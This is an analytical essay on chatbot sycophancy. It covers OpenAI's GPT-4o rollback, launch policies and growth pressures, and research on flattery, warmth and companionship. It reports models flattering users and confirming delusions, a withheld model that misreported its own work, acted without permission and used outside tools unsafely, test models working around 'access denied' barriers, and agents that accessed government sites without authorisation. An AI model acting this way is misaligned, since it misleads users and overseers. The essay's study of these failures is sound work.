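OpenAI's A/B tests also track usage, but in explaining the launch the company cited only the positive signals from users who tried the model. If the four employees are right about return visits, HH also did better on the measure of growth that the product team cared about. The people approving the launch would then have had a commercial reason to believe the positive results. This doesn't prove that anyone chose HH for the sake of growth, because a more useful model would also bring people back.

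### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to GG, an update from late March. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman conceded on X that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over more than one recent update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was among them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, but they name no source for this motive.

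Other evidence suggests that the trouble started before HH. In March, weeks before HH reached the public, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that these emails had alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before.

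GG, the March version, was also sycophantic. If the April update was the first to use the ratings as a reward, they can't explain GG's sycophancy. It may have come from the preferences of paid raters or from the example answers that the model learned to imitate. Removing the new reward would then have fixed the most embarrassing behaviour but left an older cause in place.

OpenAI's launch process also had no sycophancy test for judging GG, the earlier version. Going back to GG ended the immediate crisis because only the behaviour of HH, the update, had become a public joke. Hundreds of millions of people then used GG, with any adjustments OpenAI made along the way, as the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Some users had severe mental health crises during long conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer, and bereaved families later sued the company.

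### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May account, OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to act on rough measurements or staff impressions even when A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had said little about the April update beforehand because it expected few people to notice. The shorter post had already promised a choice of default personalities and a way of using feedback that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

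OpenAI delivered the promised choice of personalities within months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 customers could pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This was probably the easiest promise to keep, since it gives customers more of what they ask for.

For the others, the best public evidence is in OpenAI's system cards, which describe the safety testing of a release. The system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, had a section on sycophancy and reported a better score than GPT-4o's. A year later, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model again and published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). This card's sections on safety, health and hallucinations include tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance, but no sycophancy score.

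OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also includes tests of emotional reliance and deception, which only partly overlap with sycophancy. The emotional reliance tests look for answers that encourage dependence on the chatbot, and the deception tests check whether the model truthfully reports its own work. A model could pass both and still tell the man with the phone-case shop that his sales forecast is sound. OpenAI may be running sycophancy tests without publishing the results, but then only its staff know whether new models are becoming more or less sycophantic.

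OpenAI has done better at giving notice of changes. It published the August 2026 card on launch day, named the model being replaced, and disclosed a safety test on which one of the new models did worse than its predecessor. It also labelled versions by month, so users could tell the August model from the July model of the same name. When it found errors in the health scores for GPT-6 Astra, it corrected them and recorded the correction in a change log. But a new default model is a large change, and OpenAI's failure in April 2025 involved an update it considered minor, so these cards are only indirect evidence of how it handles small updates.

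Outsiders can hardly check the remaining promises. System cards report scores, so they don't show how much a tester's bad feeling counted in the final meeting, or how a reward for long-term satisfaction compares with one for immediate approval. OpenAI promised the volunteer phase only "in some cases", so skipping it for any one launch wouldn't break the promise.

The commitment to block launches is different, because a company can't quietly keep a planned model off the market for long. In September 2026 OpenAI publicly held back a planned model.

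### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the model, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

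Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Jain also said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after a model reached users.

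The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, describes tests for these faults. In one, the model is given a task that requires a web search, but its search tool is broken. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another, when the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Jain's remarks were probably based on tests like these. If so, OpenAI was refusing to give up progress it had made only weeks earlier.

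This is good evidence that OpenAI kept part of its promise. In September 2026 a poor result on deception helped to stop a launch, which would not normally have happened in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had also begun to require alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, before its own staff could use its most capable models widely.

The commercial cost of the decision is harder to judge. NPR's report mentions no discussion of lost sales, and Jain gave only safety reasons. Zeff reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, which customers would have paid for. But GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, so OpenAI gave up an improvement and kept its main product. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

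OpenAI had reasons beyond its own standards to hold the model back. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain releasing a model known to overstep that week. Many customers wouldn't have wanted the model either, because a business that lets a model work unsupervised needs to know what it did, and a false report can harm the business more than a slower one.

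Users who tried HH liked it, and no test score showed what was wrong with it. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed tests designed to catch its faults, and the reports of its cancellation don't mention any enthusiastic test users. The cancellation is some evidence that OpenAI would now stop a model that fails a sycophancy test, but little evidence of what it would do if users loved a new personality and only the vibe check went badly.

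The August 2026 update is a closer parallel, because OpenAI again had a warning from inside the company and reassuring results from real users. It had tested the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, meant for paying subscribers, in long simulated conversations with difficult users. The new model broke OpenAI's policies on self-harm more often than the model it was replacing, by a statistically significant margin. But the company saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into why the results differed.

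This decision was better founded than the one about HH. The online experiments tested for undesirable answers, which were the actual concern, whereas HH's A/B test had measured whether people were pleased. OpenAI had also deliberately made the simulated conversations unusually hard, so a worse score on them did not necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use.

Live experiments are weak at detecting rare harms, though. If a company checks n conversations and finds no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 10,000 conversations about self-harm, that is about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean many harmful answers in a product as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no sample size when it reported the result. In May 2025 it had committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements even when user data looked good, but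 in this case it launched despite having such a measurement.

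## Whether people are well served by the answers they prefer

OpenAI withdrew HH even though people in the A/B test had liked it. Such a decision makes sense only if an answer can please people and still leave them worse off. The man with the phone-case shop is a plausible example, but he is invented. Since 2025, researchers have tested the idea on thousands of real people, usually by giving groups chatbots that differ in how flattering or friendly they are and comparing how the groups fared.

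A convincing test has to measure both what people like and how they fare. Its result also depends on the comparison, because a flattering chatbot may serve people worse than an impartial one but better than no chatbot.

### Flattery after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong. Eleven chat models, including GPT-4o and a version of Claude, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

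The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much flattering replies changed these ratings compared with critical ones.

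| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants still preferred the flattery. In the live chats they rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. The same experiment therefore provides evidence that people liked the flattering replies more and were probably worse off for them, and the case for overruling users depends on both findings.

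Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People who don't notice flattery can't discount it, and they have no reason to mark it down in a rating. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The choice of comparison probably makes flattery look more powerful than it is. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told the critical chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Harsh criticism may have made people more apologetic, which would explain some of the difference. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, and the team had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

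It is also uncertain whether the critical chatbot gave better advice. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had at least judged the person to be wrong. In the live chats nobody knew who was right, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. If the critical chatbot talked a blameless person into apologising, that counted as a good result. People also rated their intentions right after the chat, and some who intended to apologise may not have done so.

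### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and ran a longer trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

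By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the researchers traced the lower satisfaction partly to this comparison, which seems to have made those people look less special.

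The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, outside their main hypotheses. Of the four main outcomes, only the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice differed significantly between the flattering and neutral groups. Participants in the flattering group felt just as well understood by other people, were just as ready to admit that they might be wrong, and had no more inflated a view of themselves. They also spent as much time with others, and their mood was no worse.

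A further experiment with 1,099 people compared one conversation with the flattering chatbot to one with the neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at seeing the other side. This fits the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured, although the two teams asked different questions.

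To see which version people would choose, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 others talk to all three, unlabelled, for three turns each. A majority (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. The conversations were short, so the result measures momentary approval, and even then almost half preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

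### Decisions that flattery did not spoil

The strongest contrary evidence is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to flatter more, or used no chatbot, and made their final choice.

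If flattery pushes people further along the way they already lean, those who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Of 249 researchers whom the economists surveyed, 82% expected this. Instead, the ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect.)

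The ordinary chatbot did flatter people, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But it also supplied facts and objections that people had overlooked, and their accuracy on questions with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Similarly, a flattering answer to the man with the phone-case shop might still save his money if it mentioned the 300 passers-by.

The more flattering chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't leave them measurably further apart than people who had no chatbot. Its users also rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

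Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn roughly how much a chatbot flatters and discount what it tells them accordingly. In support of this, AI advice narrowed the gap between the two sides more among people who used AI at least weekly than among people who used it less often. If the explanation is right, flattery misleads mainly when there is more of it than users expect. A sudden increase, like the one in ChatGPT in April 2025, would do more harm than a steady level.

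These results don't carry over easily to quarrels. When people who lean towards giving a stranger nothing give more after a chat, they have moved towards the other side but not necessarily made a better decision. The economists found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest, but someone dividing money in an experiment has less pride at stake than someone who has just shouted at a sister. The chatbot in the experiment also had the full rules of each task, whereas in a quarrel it gets only one side's account.

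The findings about preference are easier to reconcile, because both make sense if people like a moderate amount of flattery. Most people in one experiment chose flattery over neutrality, and people in the other disliked flattery beyond the ordinary level. When the economists put the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found about as much flattery on average as in their ordinary chatbot, and no upward trend over time, so many users may already be getting about as much as they want.

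### Whether warmth makes answers worse

A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything, and people have good reasons to want warmth. But warmth has a drawback if it makes answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They asked the models factual and medical questions before and after this training.

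The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger for some of the people who most needed a reliable answer, at 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief along with the question.

Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, direct replies, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warmth, rather than the retraining itself, therefore probably caused the errors. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models mostly did as well as before, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

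Even so, developers may be able to avoid the trade-off. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement and found that friendly and machine-like replies had much the same effect on how people judged their own conduct. Some of their replies were both friendly and critical, which shows that warmth does not require agreement. The difficulty seems to come from training, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits from the same text. In an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the Oxford team found that asking for warmth in a system prompt reduced reliability less than training did, and that the effect varied more between models.

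The experiment involved no users, so it can't show how often people would have believed the wrong answers or acted on them. It also didn't measure the benefits of warmth. A person who wants company on a bad evening might reasonably accept a few more factual mistakes, though probably not about the dose of a medicine.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked people's opinions of a sociable chatbot over time. They made five versions of an open model using a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant. The most sociable joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved as though it wanted to be the user's friend. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions. Participants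 talked to them about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the sociable versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people had tired a little of the sociable versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the sociable versions more helpful. An A/B test lasting a few days would have measured the early preference but missed most of its decline, which supports OpenAI's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback about HH.

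Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with the sociable versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month their wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and they consider it a possible early sign of dependence when wanting grows while liking falls. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The sociable versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

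The pattern comes from questionnaires and isn't a diagnosis. Twice as many participants, 45%, came to both like and want their chatbot more, as people do with any product that suits them. Participants also liked the moderately sociable version most and became most attached to it, while the most sociable one put people off. By the team's measurements, the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less sociable than the version people liked best, and models were becoming more sociable each year.

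The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. The sociable versions had no effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, and the data were compatible only with values between −0.05 and 0.05. This rules out all but very small average effects, which undermines claims that friendlier chatbots make the average user either healthier or ill.

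People who discussed personal matters finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. But they did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the people who discussed politics did better than that group. The personal conversations therefore probably neither helped nor directly harmed people. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker than the others because the team didn't randomly assign people to talk for a month or only once.

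The sociable versions still put people in a slightly better mood, though less so as the weeks passed, and a pleasant ten minutes has some value even if it doesn't change scores on a health questionnaire.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Many people who turn to chatbots for company report that it helps, and experiments partly support this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, over periods of up to a week. It worked better than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as well as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. In a six-week study of college students, the well-being of those given an AI companion designed for wellness improved relative to those without one.

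Another experiment in the same review found that exchanging daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than exchanging them with a chatbot. The people in the human pairs had briefly met face to face first, which may have helped. The realistic alternative to a chatbot is also often nobody, since a person who feels lonely at two in the morning may not have a willing stranger to write to.

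The worry is that regular chatbot use replaces contact with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free topics.

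People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores on each measure. But the researchers didn't assign how long anyone talked, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, if a participant's marriage broke down in the second week, the separation might make her lonelier and lead her to talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for her scores from the start of the study wouldn't account for this, because the separation happened later.

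On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and holidays or the season could have caused both.

The comparison between voices is more informative, because the researchers did assign those. People with the engaging voice talked the longest, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, these people were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, which counts against the simple idea that a more emotional chatbot is more harmful. But adjusting for time hides any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking longer.

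The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial shows little about people who talk for hours. For a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to search over 3 million conversations for emotional content. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. The paper also reports the same 28-day trial, which readers sometimes mistake for a second experiment.

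Research on dedicated companion apps has the same difficulty with cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users credited their companions with emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations, while their social media posts showed more signs of distress, and both can be true of the same person. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes earlier work and finds relief for isolated people, but also a risk that heavy, dependent use makes loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. If so, isolated people have the most to gain from these apps and also the most to lose.

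### What users' ratings reveal about harm

Experiments can't show how often flattery and dependence cause trouble in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for potential "disempowerment", meaning conversations that could give a user false beliefs or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the model.

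Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. A company that judged its model mainly by how programmers fared would see very little of the problem.

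The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, even where the user had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's judgement against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

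Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that users have noticed. A person whose chatbot agrees that his colleagues are spying on him hasn't noticed any, and he may be grateful. This is the clearest sign from everyday use that the answers people approve of can differ from those they would prefer on reflection, and it suggests that the two align again once people learn how the advice has harmed them.

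The evidence is indirect, however. Claude classified the conversations, and most of those it flagged showed only a risk of harm. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. Some may have wanted someone else to decide for them and been content with the result.

### Where liking and benefit come apart, and for how many

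The best evidence that people prefer answers that serve them badly concerns flattery in personal conflicts, where randomised experiments found that people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to make amends. The size of this effect compared with a neutral chatbot is still uncertain and may be modest. Experiments with strongly sociable chatbots found a milder problem. People grew more attached to these chatbots even though they enjoyed them less and got no measurable health benefit. Heavy use may also make people lonelier, and the extra mistakes that warm models make may harm the people who rely on them, but neither has been established. For everyday decisions with facts to check, people seem to do better with a somewhat flattering chatbot than with no chatbot.

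In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for the most serious cases. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.15% send messages that suggest a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which it defined as signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

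ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% meant roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. The groups may overlap, so the two figures can't simply be added. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of these users would have been just as ill without it, and some may have been helped by it. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how they are measured can alter the figures considerably. The estimates cover a single week, so the number of people affected at some point in a year must be larger.

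Many more people are exposed to the weaker effects. Kirk and colleagues surveyed UK adults before their trial and found that 33% had turned to AI at least once in the previous twelve months for company, socialising or emotional support, and 4% did so daily. If flattery makes some of these people slightly slower to apologise to a friend, OpenAI's three estimates would not include them.

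## How usage targets and competition shape behaviour

People sometimes return more often to a chatbot that serves them worse. A company that tests several versions of a model and releases the one that brings back the most users can therefore end up with a flattering model, even if nobody there intends it. OpenAI's push for growth in late 2025 is an unusually well-documented case because journalists reported parts of two internal memos about it.

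### From a growth figure to a change in behaviour

By April 2025 ChatGPT's product team treated the share of users who came back each day or week as an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The flattering GPT-4o update of that month did well on it. Companies often track this kind of loyalty through daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day. Averaged over a week, the figure depends on two things:

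daily active users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in the autumn of 2025. If they used it on 3.5 days a week on average (an invented figure), it had 400 million users on an average day. To raise that by 5%, OpenAI could attract another 40 million weekly users who came equally often, or get each existing user to come on about one extra day every six weeks. A slightly warmer tone or quicker replies might be enough to produce that extra day, and a change to the default model reaches almost everyone at once.

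The 5% comes from a real target. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", he wrote, and the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The Times learned of it from four employees with access to the company's Slack. (OpenAI had declared a separate "code orange" in the spring, about sycophancy.)

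Turley treated the model's manner as a growth problem. In the reported passages he doesn't ask anyone to bring flattery back, and OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The company also changed GPT-5 that month so that 65% fewer of its answers fell short of OpenAI's guide on mental health, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reproduces in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. But a deadline less than three months away favours changes that work quickly. A user who avoids signing a bad lease because of a candid answer may stay subscribed for years out of gratitude without adding anything to the December figure.

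The diagnosis may also have been wrong. GPT-5, released in August, had a cooler manner and answered harder questions more slowly. A few weeks later Google released a popular image generator, Nano Banana, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Any of these could have held back daily use, and the daily count doesn't show which did. OpenAI could separate them by giving similar groups of users a warmer model, a faster one or better images. A manager who has only the total must guess, and may make the model more agreeable when users wanted faster answers.

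### User signals and the "code red"

On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google's new Gemini 3 model had just overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. He also delayed work on advertising (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025), putting off a new source of revenue to make the product more popular. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the alert, calling it "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*, 2025).

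Altman wanted the improvement to come through "better use of user signals", and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The Journal read the phrase as a call to give users' choices more influence over training. It could also mean using those choices more carefully, such as by discarding votes for flattery. But LM Arena ranks models by what visitors like, so a team trying to top it would have little reason to discard those votes.

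OpenAI reportedly called its method of training on such signals local user preference optimization, or LUPO. People involved in the training told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day. A user who wanted help with an awkward email, for example, might see two drafts and pick one. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, and the model learned to write the kind of answer users picked. "You are training a language model to copy the users," said one person who worked on GPT-4o. The technique resembles training on paid raters' comparisons, except that these users judge answers to their own messages. Voters on LM Arena do too, and the site, then called Chatbot Arena, produced the ratings that most favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims.

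Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But an anonymous version did far better than they expected on LM Arena. OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's effect on daily active users on internal dashboards and praised that effect at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the gain in users a "wow" bump.

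Users evidently liked something that the science tests didn't measure. It was probably partly usefulness, since far more people ask ChatGPT to draft an email than to solve a physics problem, and partly flattery. The votes alone can't show how much each contributed. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users responded so well.

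LUPO may also explain why GG, the March 2025 version that OpenAI restored in the April rollback, was already sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in April. The Journal's sources say side-by-side choices had been part of GPT-4o's training since before its release. If both accounts are right, OpenAI removed the ratings reward in April but left the older signal from side-by-side choices in place.

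OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the rest. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much weight each input gets or seeing sycophancy scores for each release. The race with Google also left less time for preparation. According to Low's copy of the article, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it.

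### Why free users lost the model router

Later that month OpenAI withdrew a feature that gave many people better answers. When it launched GPT-5 in August, it had added a router, software that analyses each question and sends it to either a fast, cheap model or a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, sometimes for minutes. Until then users had picked models from a menu. Altman said soon after the launch that the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, it rose from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

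On 11 December OpenAI removed the router for users of its free tier and its low-cost Go plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest of the new models and the cheapest to run, unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) reports that a person familiar with the matter told WIRED the router had reduced daily active users.

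Users' impatience is a plausible reason for the fall. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, told WIRED that it is "just not very engaging" to make people wait 20 seconds while a model reasons. OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button that lets users cut the reasoning short, which suggests the company knew the delay annoyed them.

Cost is an equally plausible reason for the removal. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as an instant one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% increases the average cost of an answer by about half, and free users pay none of it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money and suggests that OpenAI expected many people not to notice. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits a decision to save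 money on people who don't pay much. But subscribers may also be more willing to wait, because more of them use ChatGPT for difficult work.

The router may also have chosen badly between models. A question about boiling eggs doesn't need a reasoning model, and people who waited a minute for an ordinary answer had good reason to complain. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by their feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return for them once the technology improved. If only speed or cost had mattered, OpenAI could have kept the router and set it to choose the reasoning model less often. Instead, OpenAI removed it altogether, which suggests that the company didn't trust it to choose well.

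These motives all favoured the same decision, so it isn't evidence of which mattered most. The reported fall in daily use fits users' impatience or poor routing better than cost, but the report comes from one unnamed source who gave no figure. OpenAI could test impatience directly by delaying the same answers for some users and counting how many came back.

The least convincing reason for the rollback is the one in OpenAI's release note, "to maximize choice". Free users could still select the reasoning model, but they gained no new option, and fewer than 1% of them had used a reasoning model when they had to pick it from a menu. The man with the phone-case shop might gladly wait a minute for an answer that checked his sales forecast, but he would have to know that his question needed the reasoning model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) still told free and Go users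 to select "Think" for a harder question. The rollback also stopped ChatGPT from routing distressed users' messages to reasoning models, which OpenAI justified by citing the newer Instant model's better safety scores.

### An invented market with two companies

Competition can push a company towards flattery even if it would rather be candid. Suppose two companies share the whole chatbot market. If both are candid, each gets half the customers. If only one flatters, it gets 60%. If both flatter, each still gets half, but all customers get worse advice.

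| | Birch is candid | Birch flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is candid | Alder 50%, Birch 50% | Alder 40%, Birch 60% |
| Alder flatters | Alder 60%, Birch 40% | Alder 50%, Birch 50% |

Whatever Birch does, Alder gains ten points of market share by flattering its customers, going from 50% to 60% if Birch is candid and from 40% to 50% if Birch flatters. Birch is in the same position, so both flatter and end up with the shares they started with, while their customers are worse off. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the main losers are the customers rather than the players. Either company could refuse to flatter, but it would lose ten points. Both could accept a rule against flattery without losing any customers, provided that it bound them both.

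If users notice flattery and dislike it, a company that flatters alone might get 45% of the market instead of 60%, leaving its candid rival with 55%. Alder then does better by being candid whatever Birch does. It gets 50% instead of 45% if Birch is candid, and 55% instead of 50% if Birch flatters. Even a company that cares only about market share is no longer under pressure to flatter. That pressure exists only if flattering alone wins more than half the market.

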